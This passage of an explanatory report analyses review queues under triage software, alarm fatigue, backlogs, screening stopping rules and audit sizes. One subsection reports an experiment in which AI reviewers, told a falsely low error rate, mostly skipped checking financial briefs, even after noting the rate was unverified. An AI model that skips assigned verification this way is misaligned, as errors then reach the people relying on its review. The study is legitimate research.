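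Checking also takes time, and false flags leave less of it. At a utilisation of 0.95, the 263 spare minutes would allow at most 18 more seconds for each unflagged item, and none if the false flags had already used them up. The students' checking made their steering worse, whereas a radiologist's would lengthen the queue, and radiologists tend to read faster when the queue grows. A reader who distrusts the software may well read unflagged scans more carefully on a quiet shift, but may want to do the same on a busy one and not have the time. No study described here has measured the combined effect of distrust and time pressure on a worklist.

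### Air traffic controllers who act before the alert

False alerts don't always weaken people's responses. Air traffic control systems issue conflict alerts when two aircraft are about to come too close together. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route control were unnecessary "nuisance" alerts.

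Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined whether frequent false alerts made controllers ignore true alerts or respond to them late. They used radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how soon. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond late, and aircraft did not come too close together more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

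This evidence is valuable because it comes from experienced people doing their real job. But a comparison of five facilities could miss a moderate effect, especially as the facilities probably differed in traffic and staffing. The alerts were also right about half the time, much more often than the flags in the running example or the alarms on the Philadelphia ward.

The early responses suggest that controllers coped because they watch the aircraft all the time, so they have often already noticed what an alert is about and don't depend on it to direct their attention. A radiologist can't notice anything in a scan that nobody has opened. The closest equivalent would be to read each scan before seeing the software's result, which a sorted list makes difficult. Wickens and colleagues started from the alerts, so their data leave out any conflict for which the system gave no alert.

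### When hospitals cut the number of alarms

If false alarms draw attention away from other patients, those patients should do better when a hospital removes some of the alarms. Few studies have tested this. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications, five of which were reviews. Earlier reviews described fewer false alarms and faster responses after hospitals introduced smarter alarm systems. But Ong and colleagues found little direct evidence that better alarm management helps staff watch over patients, reduces staff's mental workload or makes patients safer.

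Yang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by the monitor manufacturer Philips (2026), report one of the largest recent reductions in alarms. After a hospital made its alarms depend on set conditions, the median number per patient per day fell by 75% in a paediatric intensive care unit and by 82% in a second unit. Two years later the reduction was still 74%. Staff did not have to escalate patients' care more often than before. Fewer alarms leave more patients unflagged at any given moment, and a rise in escalations would have suggested that the lost alarms had been useful. However, a few missed deteriorations could easily go unnoticed in such a count, and Philips has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

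None of the studies described here measured whether alarm load affects how often people miss problems in unflagged items. Drew and colleagues counted alarms, Bonafide and colleagues timed responses to them, and Ancker and colleagues recorded whether clinicians accepted reminders. The LungIMPACT researchers' warning that false positives could cause vigilance fatigue in people who report X-rays is plausible, but these studies don't establish it.

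A more suitable set of outcomes might include harms that the alarm can't detect. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, researchers randomised 18 hospital wards to reduce or stop their use of bed and chair alarms, which sound when a patient gets up. They counted pressure injuries and medication errors as well as the falls that the alarms are supposed to prevent. A radiology department could similarly change the number of false flags from week to week and have experts re-read a sample of the unflagged scans.

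### Choosing a threshold

The most direct way to reduce false flags is to raise the score at which the software flags an item, but this leaves more true cases unflagged. The table shows the results for 1,000 items at a utilisation of 0.95, with the running example in the middle. It assumes that the software's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for true cases and for other items.

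| | Low threshold | Running example | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 90% | 75% |
| False flags | 294 | 98 | 29 |
| True cases flagged, of 20 | 19.6 | 18 | 15 |
| Share of flags that are true | 6% | 15.5% | 34% |
| Average wait, unflagged items | 135 min | 107 min | 99 min |
| Average wait, all true cases | 9.5 min | 15.5 min | 28.5 min |

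Raising the threshold from low to middle seems worthwhile if false flags do any harm at all. It removes 196 false flags, while fewer than 2 true cases lose theirs, a ratio of about 120 to 1. Unflagged items wait 28 minutes less. Raising the threshold again removes only 69 more false flags, while 3 more true cases lose theirs, a ratio of 23 to 1. The other unflagged items wait 8 minutes less, but each of those 3 patients waits about an hour and a half longer.

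Those patients' scans also have no flag when someone reads them. If that made readers 32 percentage points less likely to find the case, as in Nottingham, they would miss about one more case per 1,000 items. To make up for that, they would have to be about 6 points more likely to find each of the 15 cases that still have a flag. That could happen, since a third of the flags would now be true and readers might take them more seriously. Readers would also see a true case in one of every 191 unflagged items instead of one in 442, which might reduce the prevalence effect a little. But a department should check for both benefits before relying on them.

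Many hospitals could make the easier kind of improvement, because their monitors are set to the equivalent of the low threshold. The hospital that Drew and colleagues studied set the upper heart-rate limit at 130 beats a minute instead of the manufacturer's default of 150. It also added sound to alarms for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, which by default appeared only as text. Patients with persistent atrial fibrillation then became one of the main sources of excessive alarms.

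Monitors can also filter out brief alarms by waiting before they sound, an option review software doesn't have. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A 30-second wait would have silenced all of those and delayed the rest by 30 seconds. Some of the short alarms may have ended only because a nurse responded, so the wait could do more harm than that delay alone. A stored scan doesn't change while it waits, so a delay would not separate its true flags from its false ones.

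Before raising a threshold, a department can look for false flags it can remove without losing true ones. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use all seven available heart signals to detect abnormal rhythms, because false alarms occurred when some of those signals were weak. They also propose sounding the atrial fibrillation alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops. Similarly, a scan program could compare each scan with the patient's previous report and flag a known abnormality only if it had changed. Staff would have to test this comparison carefully, because an error could hide a new finding next to an old one.

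## When unflagged items stop being reviewed under load

The waits calculated so far apply only when reviewers can keep up with the work. When they can't, some items go unread, and if flagged items always come first, the unread ones are unflagged.

### Eight items left at the end of a shift

Suppose 13 items arrive each hour and the reviewer in the running example can read 12. Over an 8-hour shift, 104 items arrive and the reviewer reads 96, leaving 8 unread. The software has flagged about 12 of the 104, and the reviewer reads all of those, so the 8 unread items are about 9% of the 92 or so unflagged ones.

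Reordering changes which items are left unread, but not how many. The more items the software flags, the larger the share of unflagged items that go unread, because the same number of unread items comes from a smaller group.

| Arrivals per hour | Unread after 8 hours | Share of all items | Share of unflagged items, if 11.6% have flags | Share of unflagged items, if 40% have flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
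| 13 | 8 | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| 14 | 16 | 14% | 16% | 24% |
| 16 | 32 | 25% | 28% | 42% |

Reading flagged items first is a sensible way to choose which items go unread, for the condition that the software looks for. Only one unflagged item in 442 is a true case, so the 8 items left unread each shift would include one about once in 55 shifts. If the reviewer worked in order of arrival and left the last 8 items unread, they would include a true case about once in 6 shifts. Items showing a condition that the software doesn't look for are slightly more likely to go unread than if the reviewer worked in order of arrival, unless a false flag moves them up.

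One bad shift does little harm if the following ones are quieter. At a utilisation of 0.95, the reviewer has time for 0.6 extra items an hour and clears the 8 leftovers in about 13 working hours. But if 13 items arrive every hour on every shift, the leftovers accumulate. What happens to them depends on the order in which the reviewer takes the unflagged items.

If reviewers read unflagged items oldest first, they eventually read every item, but each shift's unflagged items wait about 46 minutes of working time longer than the previous shift's. After 250 shifts, roughly a working year, 2,000 items are unread and a new unflagged item waits almost 24 shifts, while a new flagged item still waits less than 6 minutes.

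If the reviewer takes the newest items first, they read most unflagged items promptly but never read about 9% of them. Once newer arrivals have pushed an item far down the queue, the reviewer is unlikely to get back to it.

Items can also expire because the patient goes home, the treating doctor acts on their own reading of the X-ray, or the department closes old requests. Expiry stops the backlog from growing, but the same 9% still go unread. If the reviewer takes the oldest first and unflagged items expire after 16 working hours, the wait reaches that limit after about 21 shifts. From then on, the reviewer spends most of the time on items that are about to expire. Taking the newest first would leave the same number unread, but the rest would be read much sooner.

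A maximum wait like the one tested in Hamburg can't fix this. If the overload lasts, every unflagged item reaches the limit, and the flagged items then have to wait as well.

A department may not see this in its figures, because turnaround time is recorded only for items that someone has finished reviewing. If reviewers take the newest items first, the average turnaround can look excellent while the number of unread items grows.

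### When reading an item is worth the time

Leaving some items unread may be the right decision. Reading an item pays when

p × s × K > t + D

Here p is the chance the item contains the finding, s is the chance the reviewer would spot it, and K is the harm from a miss. On the other side, t is the reading time and D is the harm from delaying everything behind the item. It is convenient to measure K, t and D in minutes of the reviewer's time.

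D is easy to forget and can be by far the largest downside of reading an item. A 5-minute reading delays the items already waiting behind it and every later arrival until the queue next empties, which can take a long time in a busy department. The table applies this to an unflagged item in the running example, where p is 0.23%, and assumes that the reviewer always spots the finding.

| | Utilisation 0.83 | Utilisation 0.95 |
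|---|---|---|
| Total waiting that one reading adds for other items | 147 min | 1,888 min |
| Cost of a miss above which reading pays, ignoring delay | 37 hours | 37 hours |
| The same, if a minute of waiting costs 1/100 of a minute of reading | 48 hours | 176 hours |

Catching a clot in the lung is surely worth more than 176 hours of a radiologist's time, so the rule does not justify leaving such scans unread. Catching a typing error in a small benefit claim is probably worth less than 37 hours of a reviewer's time, in which case even a reviewer with nobody waiting should do something else.

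Skipping unflagged items also barely helps the flagged ones. Flagged items account for less than one of the 1,888 minutes, because they go ahead of the unflagged backlog anyway. When a radiologist skips an unflagged scan, the patients who benefit are the others with unflagged scans.

When utilisation stays above 1, the queue never empties and D has no finite value. Reading one item then means leaving another unread, so the reviewer does best by choosing the items with the most expected benefit per minute. If reading times and the harm from a miss are similar for all items, the reviewer reads flagged items first and only unflagged ones go unread. Strict priority is therefore a reasonable response to overload if the scores are right.

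### How congestion raises the threshold for checking

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a theoretical preprint, build the cost of delay into the reviewer's decision about each item. Their reviewers check drafts written by AI. A quick look gives the reviewer an estimate, π, of the chance that a draft contains an error. The reviewer then chooses a checking time, r, that minimises

θ × r + K × π × e^(−κr)

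The first term is the cost of checking, at θ per hour. The second is the expected loss from a missed error, which shrinks as the reviewer keeps looking. The reviewer's skill, κ, determines how fast it shrinks.

At the start of a check, each hour costs θ and reduces the expected loss at a rate of κ × K × π. If the first figure is larger, even a brief check isn't worthwhile. The reviewer should therefore pass a draft without checking it whenever its risk is below

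π* = θ / (κ × K)

Above this threshold, the best checking time is ln(π / π*) / κ, so it rises slowly as the risk increases.

The penalty θ rises as the queue gets longer, because time spent on one draft delays all the others. The threshold rises with it, so the reviewer passes more drafts without a check and spends less time on the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo stress that a reviewer need not be lazy or biased to do this, since it is the best policy for someone who takes everyone's waiting into account.

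In the worked example, risky drafts become more common while the arrival rate stays the same. Reviewers have more to check, and more missed errors come back as extra work. Utilisation rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and the risk threshold for checking rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Under the formula, a draft with a 20% risk of error would go from getting about 19 minutes of checking to getting none. Checking can therefore fall off well before a team is overloaded, even as more drafts contain errors.

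The numbers are only illustrative. To calculate θ, Bartolucci and Vivo multiply by the arrival rate, which gives a cost per hour, but the rest of the formula needs a cost per draft. They also have no data on people. The radiologists in the study by Ibanez and colleagues read faster when more cases were waiting, as the model predicts, but that may just be because a long list is stressful.

The model fits unflagged items quite well, since a missing flag is one of the signs that lower a reviewer's estimate of risk. In the model, though, errors return to the same team as rework, which gives reviewers a reason to catch them. When a radiologist misses a cancer, the later work falls to an oncologist, so a department that counts only its own time overestimates how much time skipping saves.

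### An experiment with AI reviewers

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), also a preprint, calculates a break-even error rate for one task and tests whether reviewers follow it. The reviewers were all AI systems running Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

Each reviewer received a short brief with nine financial figures, three for each of three companies, that another AI system had supposedly drafted. It could look up the companies' official filings one line at a time. Lijo instructed the reviewer to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours lost. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average only if more than 27 / 600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error.

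When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, their choices were close to the best ones under this calculation. At an error rate of 2%, three quarters of them checked nothing. At 5%, where neither option was much better than the other, 54% checked every line, and from 10% upwards all of them did. Only 4% of the reviews stopped partway.

They would have done slightly better with partial checks. In a separate test, a single lookup caught about a third of the errors Lijo had planted, because the reviewers chose suspicious lines to look up. At that rate, one lookup is worth doing once the error rate passes about 1.6%, well below the 4.5% that justifies a full check. The equivalent for an overloaded radiologist would be to look quickly at every unflagged scan instead of reading some fully and skipping the rest. Nobody has shown that a quick look catches a similar share of findings.

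The break-even rate also depends heavily on how bad a miss is. If avoiding a miss in the running example were worth 10 hours of reading time, a 5-minute reading would be worthwhile only for items with at least a 0.83% chance of being a true case. Every flagged item would meet that threshold, but the average unflagged item would not. If avoiding a miss were worth 100 hours, the threshold would fall to 0.083%, and the average unflagged item would easily meet it. Two departments with identical software could therefore disagree about whether to read the same unflagged items.

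Lijo wrote the costs into the instructions, so the experiment mainly shows that the model can do the arithmetic it is given. A radiologist has no agreed figure for the cost of a missed tumour and no stated error rate. We still don't know what people do when an item looks unlikely to matter and the list is long, and records from real workplaces would be better evidence than this experiment.

### X-rays and alerts that nobody reviewed

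The clearest official case comes from Portsmouth in southern England. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health services in England, found a backlog of 23,000 chest X-rays from the preceding 12 months that no radiologist or other suitably trained clinician had formally reviewed. The CQC told the hospital trust to take immediate action.

A small daily shortfall is enough to produce such a backlog, which amounts to 63 X-rays a day. At 2 minutes each, the typical reading time in the Singapore study before radiologists had the report tool, those would take about two hours a day to read. That is less than half a full-time job, although a careful review of older X-rays could take longer.

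The CQC had criticised the radiology department's governance, not any software. Portsmouth is therefore evidence that hospitals can leave large numbers of X-rays unreported even when no software reorders them. Sorting software would have affected which X-rays ended up in the backlog, but it would not have supplied the missing two hours.

The problem went beyond one trust. In a national review published in July 2018, the CQC found that hospitals varied significantly in how long they took to report scans, and widely in how they monitored and managed their backlogs. This review also concerned staffing and management, so it can't show how reordering affects a backlog, but it does suggest that monitoring the backlog matters a great deal.

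Software could still cause neglect in a department that is barely keeping up, because ruling out false flags can use up the little spare time its reviewers have. It may also cause neglect indirectly, if managers see that flagged scans get prompt reports and feel less need to hire someone to read the rest. This indirect effect is a guess, since none of these inquiries examined it.

Computer security teams face a similar problem with alerts about possible intrusions, which their software grades by severity. An analyst who starts with the most severe alerts may never reach the bottom of the list, so a real intrusion that the software graded as minor may go unreviewed.

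In security monitoring, software can cause the overload as well as determine which items go unreviewed. A hospital has to read its scans whether or not it has triage software, but a security alert exists only because a program raised it. A security team can reduce its workload by raising the alert threshold, but intrusions that fall below the new threshold then produce no alert.

It is hard to know how many low-severity alerts go uninvestigated. Companies that sell alert-handling tools publish surveys on this, but they benefit from a high figure, and respondents are poor judges of how much they have ignored. No independent study described here has counted these alerts. A team could get a reliable count from its own logs by calculating the share of alerts at each severity that someone opened.

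### Food benefits and the value of ordinary review

Setting aside time for unflagged items can keep them from being neglected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates the effect of this in SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states where payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the benefit costs themselves, which gives them a strong reason to recheck cases before paying.

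The simulation used official records of errors in SNAP cases from 2024. In the combined approach, reviewers first check every discrepancy an AI system has flagged, starting with the cases a separate statistical model rates as riskiest. They then search the unflagged cases in the ordinary way, again in order of risk. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time.

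Twenty-seven jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) started with error rates of 6% or more. The table shows how many of them each approach could bring below that level.

| Assumption about the AI system | Flags only | Flags, then ordinary review of unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of the errors it can detect (main assumption) | 19 | 26 |
| Flags 60% of them | 17 | 25 |
| Flags all of them | 21 | 27 |
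| Can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| Can detect more kinds of error | 27 | 27 |

The results depend much less on the AI system when people also review the unflagged cases. With flags alone, the number of successful jurisdictions ranges from 14 to 27, depending on which kinds of error the system can detect. With ordinary review added, it ranges only from 25 to 27. This is because some errors leave no trace in the documents, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. The system can't flag those, however accurate it is, but a person who searches the case may find them.

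Ordinary review without flags did almost as well, reaching the target in 25 jurisdictions, but typically cost about seven times as much as the combined approach. Adding flags to ordinary review therefore saves money, while the ordinary review still protects against what the flags miss.

This protection is also the first to go in an overload, because reviewers reach the unflagged cases only after finishing all the flagged ones. If staff time ran out before they got to the unflagged cases, the combined approach would correct the same errors as flags alone, and under the main assumptions 19 jurisdictions would succeed instead of 26. The simulation avoids this problem by letting states pay for as much review as they need, up to the entire caseload.

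Some unflagged errors go unreviewed even when reviewers have unlimited time, because reviewers don't search the rest of a case after checking its flags. A false flag on someone's rent can therefore keep anyone from noticing a mistake in their wages. This is one reason the District of Columbia narrowly missed the target. When Chohlas-Wood let reviewers also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, and work through all cases strictly in order of risk, all 27 jurisdictions met it, though usually at a higher cost.

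No AI system read any case files for this study, and the detection and correction rates are assumptions, so the size of the savings is uncertain. The conclusion about undetectable errors is more reliable, because a program can only check the information in the file.

### Conditions that make abandonment likely

US radiology may be close to sustained overload, in which some items must go unread or wait ever longer. PhillyVoice's *Wait times for medical imaging results have doubled amid a radiologist shortage* (2026) describes a study of more than 2.6 million scans of Medicare patients. The time from scan to result was fairly stable from 2014 to 2021, then rose sharply. For outpatients, it rose another 27% between 2023 and 2024, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026).

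A long flat period followed by a sudden rise fits a queue approaching its capacity. Cindy Yuan, one of the researchers, suggested that radiologists may have no capacity left to absorb more work. The researchers blame a shortage of radiologists rather than software. Their figures are evidence of delay but can't show abandonment, because a study of the time to interpretation excludes scans that nobody interpreted.

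Overload is more likely to last where anyone can submit work. In the theoretical preprint *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling an office's staff would postpone overload by only 2.6 years. Hospitals are better placed because they have some control over how many patients they scan.

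When findings are rare, each unread item looks harmless, and by the break-even rule reading one is worth less. There is little evidence that people abandon items for this reason. Lijo's reviewers skipped most briefs when errors were rare, but they were AI systems with explicit costs. In laboratory studies of rare targets, people still searched, but they searched less and missed more. The nearest workplace evidence comes from the children's ward in Philadelphia, where 99% of alarms needed no action and some went more than an hour without a response.

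The CQC's review called for national standards on reporting times because England had none. The Royal College of Radiologists' follow-up, *CQC Radiology review*, repeats the regulator's finding that without such standards trusts "can be unclear about what good looks like". This uncertainty could plausibly let a backlog grow unnoticed, but neither body compared hospitals with and without deadlines.

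A deadline doesn't create reading time either, so reports will still be late when there are too few readers. Rahman, in *The 'scanxiety' crisis is holding back the NHS*, writes that nearly a million imaging studies in England missed a one-month reporting target in a single year. She co-founded a company that reports scans for hospitals, so she has a commercial interest in the problem. As her figure illustrates, a deadline does make late reports countable, whereas the X-rays in Portsmouth could not be counted until inspectors looked for them.

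A lack of feedback may be the most important condition, because it hides the others. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors increase as review gets thinner. Suppose the reviewers in the running example have been finding both unflagged cases in every 1,000 items. If they stop reading unflagged items, they will find none, and someone who looks only at the records could take this as proof that the unflagged items contain no cases.

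Another of Lijo's tests, again only with AI reviewers, indicates how much harm such a false belief can do. When 30% of the briefs contained an error but the instructions gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviewers checked nothing, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. No wrong figure reached the client when reviewers knew the true rate. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. A warning to treat the rate as unverified hardly helped, as 26 of the 40 reviewers who received it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

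The only way to correct such a belief is to keep reading some of the items that seem safe to skip. Lijo calculates that it takes about 67 checked briefs without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 442 unflagged items is a true case would mean reading more than 1,300 of them without finding one, which would take about 110 hours at 5 minutes each. An overloaded department is unlikely to find that time. The 8 items it leaves unread each shift would include a true case only about once in 55 shifts, so it could keep skipping them for months before a patient came back with the missed condition.

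## How to decide formally that the rest need not be read

An overloaded department can stop reading some unflagged items without anyone deciding that it should. In other fields, people rank items by likely relevance, read from the top, and deliberately stop before the end. They have to justify where they stop, and the research on how to do so applies directly to unflagged items.

### Ranking, reading and stopping

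A *systematic review* gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works. A database search may return thousands of titles and abstracts, and normally two people read every one. In *prioritised screening*, reviewers first label a small set of records as relevant or irrelevant, and a program uses the labels to rank the remaining records. The reviewers read the top few, the program uses their decisions to rank the rest again, and this repeats until the reviewers decide to stop. Lawyers use much the same method to search a company's files for documents they must hand over in a lawsuit.

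The aim is high *recall*, the share of all relevant items that the reviewers have found. A common target is 95%. Nobody knows the true recall until someone has read everything, because the total includes any relevant items still unread. A stopping rule therefore estimates how many relevant items are left.

### Low elusion with poor recall

*Elusion* is the share of unread items that turn out to be relevant. The two measures are related as follows:

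recall = items found / (items found + elusion × number of unread items)

Suppose the reviewer in the running example reads the 116 flagged items, finds 18 true cases and stops. The 884 unread items contain the other 2, so elusion is only 0.23%. But those 2 are 10% of the 20 true cases, so recall is 90%.

The same elusion rate can occur with much lower recall. If the 1,000 items contained only 4 true cases and the software flagged 2 of them, elusion would again be about 0.2%, but recall would be 50%. An elusion rate is therefore of little use without the number of cases people found and the number of items they left unread.

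Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, point out that recall can differ between two collections even when 2% of the unread documents are relevant in both. In their example, the ranking worked well in the first collection, so reviewers stopped early and left many more documents unread than in the second, where the ranking worked badly. Recall is lower in the first collection because 2% of its larger unread pile amounts to more missed documents.

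### Rules of thumb

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant items in a row, such as 50. But long runs are normal when relevant items are rare. In the running example, a reviewer who starts on the unflagged pile has an 89% chance of reading 50 items without finding a true case, even though the pile contains a tenth of all true cases.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested this rule on 21 collections from completed reviews, with 100 runs on each. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents saved 41% of the reading on average, but recall fell short of 95% in 39% of the runs. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) report in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that the 5th percentile of recall in these tests was as low as 53%.

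Under a second rule, reviewers stop once the discovery curve, which plots relevant items found against items read, becomes much flatter than before. With a good ranking, the curve rises steeply and then bends. In the running example, it becomes about 69 times flatter at item 116, where the flagged items end, but the last 2 cases are still beyond the bend. A sharp bend shows that the program has run out of items that resemble the ones it recognises, but it provides little information about relevant items that look different.

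The curve can also rise again after it flattens. Kempny, Annac and colleagues suggest in *When to stop reviewing* (2026) that ranking works best for narrow questions, where the relevant studies have similar characteristics. If a review covers two kinds of study and the program has learned mainly from one, the curve may flatten after the first kind and rise again at the second. In that case, reviewers who stop when the curve first flattens will miss studies of the second kind.

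Reviewers can also estimate the number of relevant documents in advance from a random sample, then stop once they have found 95% of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated what would happen with 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, and a sample of 1,000. In 48% of cases the estimate is too low, and reviewers stop before reaching 95% recall. In another 29% it is so high that they never find 95% of the estimated number and read everything. The rule saves work and achieves 95% recall in only 23% of cases.

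Kempny and colleagues tested three rules in 35,000 simulated screenings with ASReview, a widely used screening program. They used five completed reviews, so they knew which studies were relevant. The last two columns are averages over 7,000 simulations for each review.

| Review | Records | Relevant | Share read before the last relevant study appeared | Longest run of irrelevant records before then |
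|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bos | 4,878 | 10 | 2.9% | about 100 |
| Hall | 8,793 | 104 | 13.0% | about 840 |
| Van der Waal | 1,970 | 33 | 38.2% | about 450 |
| Appenzeller-Herzog | 2,873 | 26 | 43.1% | about 900 |
| Donners | 975 | 74 | 76.9% | about 140 |

No fixed percentage or run length suits all five reviews. Estimating the total in advance worked in only 2% of simulations. It missed at least one study in 58% and overestimated the total in the other 40%. Kempny and colleagues counted a single missed study as a failure, a stricter standard than 95% recall. Even without those simulations, the table makes any rule of thumb hard to defend, because reviewers don't know in advance whether their review will resemble Bos or Donners.

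Kempny and colleagues also describe a real review of more than 35,000 records, in which the reviewers stopped after 100 irrelevant ones in a row and left over 32,000 unread. When they checked the reference lists of the included studies, they found more relevant studies among the records they had left out.

### Testing a random sample of the remainder

Under Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's own rule, reviewers follow the ranking for a while, then switch to reading a random sample of the remaining documents. They stop once the sample contains so few relevant documents that recall below the target would be implausible.

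To apply the test, the reviewers work out K, the smallest number of relevant documents in the unread pile that would put recall below the target:

K = (all found so far / target recall) − found before sampling + 1, rounded down

They then calculate the chance that a random sample would contain as few relevant documents as theirs if the pile had contained K of them. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives this chance. If the chance is below 5%, they can stop with 95% confidence that they have reached the target.

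Suppose the reviewer in the running example has found the 18 flagged cases and wants to show that recall is at least 85%. Three cases left among the 884 unflagged items would mean a recall of 86%, and four would mean 82%, so K is 4. The chance that a random sample of n items misses all four is about (1 − n/884)⁴, which drops below 5% only when n reaches 466. The reviewer therefore has to read more than half of the unflagged items, and even more if the sample contains a case.

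The test is much more efficient for a large collection. With 100 times as many items, the reviewer would have found 1,800 cases, and 200 would remain among 88,400 unflagged items. A random sample of 5,000, less than 6% of the unflagged items, would contain about 11 of the missed cases, which is few enough to show that recall is above 85%. A national screening programme could therefore run such a test by reading a fairly small share of its unflagged items, but a single night's worklist is far too small.

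In the simulations, the random-sample rule missed its 95% recall target in 3.3% of runs, within the 5% it allows. It saved only 15% of the reading on average, compared with 41% for the unreliable rule of 50 in a row. A variant that treats the latest documents in the ranking as if they were a random sample did slightly better, saving 17% and missing the target in about 1% of runs. It relies on documents ranked next being at least as likely to be relevant as those ranked last. This was true in the simulations but could fail for a type of case that the program consistently ranks last.

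### Whether recall is the right target

Two papers from June 2026 argue that reviewers often don't need a fixed recall. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) proposes stopping when the documents read so far contain enough information for a decision. On a standard set of reviews of diagnostic tests, this greatly reduced the reading, and in most cases the conclusion agreed with the one from all the evidence. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) weighs the expected value of further documents against the cost of reading them. Under the costs and payoffs tested, its rules generally gave a better overall return than rules based on recall, for systematic reviews and for searches for earlier inventions that might invalidate a patent.

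These approaches make sense when all the documents bear on one answer. If twenty trials have shown that a drug works, the twenty-first may change nothing. But each unflagged scan concerns a different patient, and finding 18 clots in other people doesn't help the two whose clots are in the unread pile. Only the cost-benefit approach still applies, and it becomes the break-even calculation for a single item.

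Practice is less rigorous than the research. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, a 2025 survey of published reviews, found 96 in which software excluded records that nobody had read. Fifty-seven did not state a stopping rule, and only seven discussed the possible biases or limitations. About 70% of those from Cochrane, a leading producer of medical reviews, gave no rule. Yet according to Callaghan and colleagues, Cochrane's handbook did not recommend stopping early as of 2024.

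Callaghan and colleagues want any stopping rule in a systematic review to let users set a target recall and see how confident they can be of having reached it. They also rule out settings that users could choose well only if they already knew the results, such as how many irrelevant records in a row should end screening. Reviewers who stop for lack of time or money should still report how much they may have missed.

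### How many unflagged items to audit

A department can check its unflagged pile by having experts read a random sample. If the true elusion is p, the chance of finding nothing in n items is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is 3, so if the experts find nothing, the department can be 95% confident that elusion is below about 3/n.

The table converts this bound into recall for the running example, assuming that readers find all 18 flagged cases in every 1,000 items and that each audited item takes 5 minutes.

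| Items audited, none with the finding | Upper bound on elusion | Lower bound on recall | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 40% | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 67% | 25 hours |
| 1,320 | 0.23% | 90% | 110 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 250 hours |

Even if an audit of 100 items finds no missed cases, the software could miss more than half of the cases.

If elusion really is 0.23%, an audit of 1,320 items has a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case and will find three on average. Software that performs exactly as expected would therefore almost always fail an audit that allows no missed cases. A sensible audit has to allow for some, which raises the upper bound on elusion. With three cases in 1,320 items, that bound is about 0.59%, and recall could be as low as 78%.

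These figures hold only if the auditors recognise every case. If they recognise only a share s, the sample has to be 1/s times as large. In the American mammography data that Bernstein and colleagues analysed, radiologists had originally missed 37% of the cancers in the lower-scoring pile at the higher threshold. Auditors who missed the same share would have to read about 2,100 items instead of 1,320, which would take 175 hours. If the department stopped at 1,320, a clean audit would show a recall of at least 85%, not 90%.

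Having two auditors read every item is less efficient. Even if their misses were unrelated, they would need about 1,530 items, or 3,060 readings instead of 2,100. Mixing known positives into the sample, as Evans and colleagues did in a clinic, is more useful because it gives an estimate of s. Reading only the items on which the software and the report disagree, as the LungIMPACT experts did, saves a lot of time but can't reveal a case that both missed.

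Auditors also cannot recognise a finding that no expert can see on the image. The same problem affects research on document screening. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* acknowledges that the human decisions it used as the correct answers probably contain errors, partly from fatigue. In medicine, auditors can also wait and count how many patients with a normal report later turn out to have the disease.

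### One reader instead of two for low-risk mammograms

The Swedish MASAI trial did this for a much smaller step than leaving mammograms unread, which was having one radiologist read them instead of two. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the trial changed the usual double reading for half of the women. A program called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all mammograms at each score. Two radiologists still read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see every score, along with marks on suspicious areas for scores of 8 and above. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

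The researchers set limits in advance. After 80,000 women had joined, they checked that AI-supported screening was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, the lowest rate they would accept as safe. It was finding 6.1, compared with 5.1 under standard reading. The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The researchers would accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in these cancers, which they calculated would take about 100,000 women.

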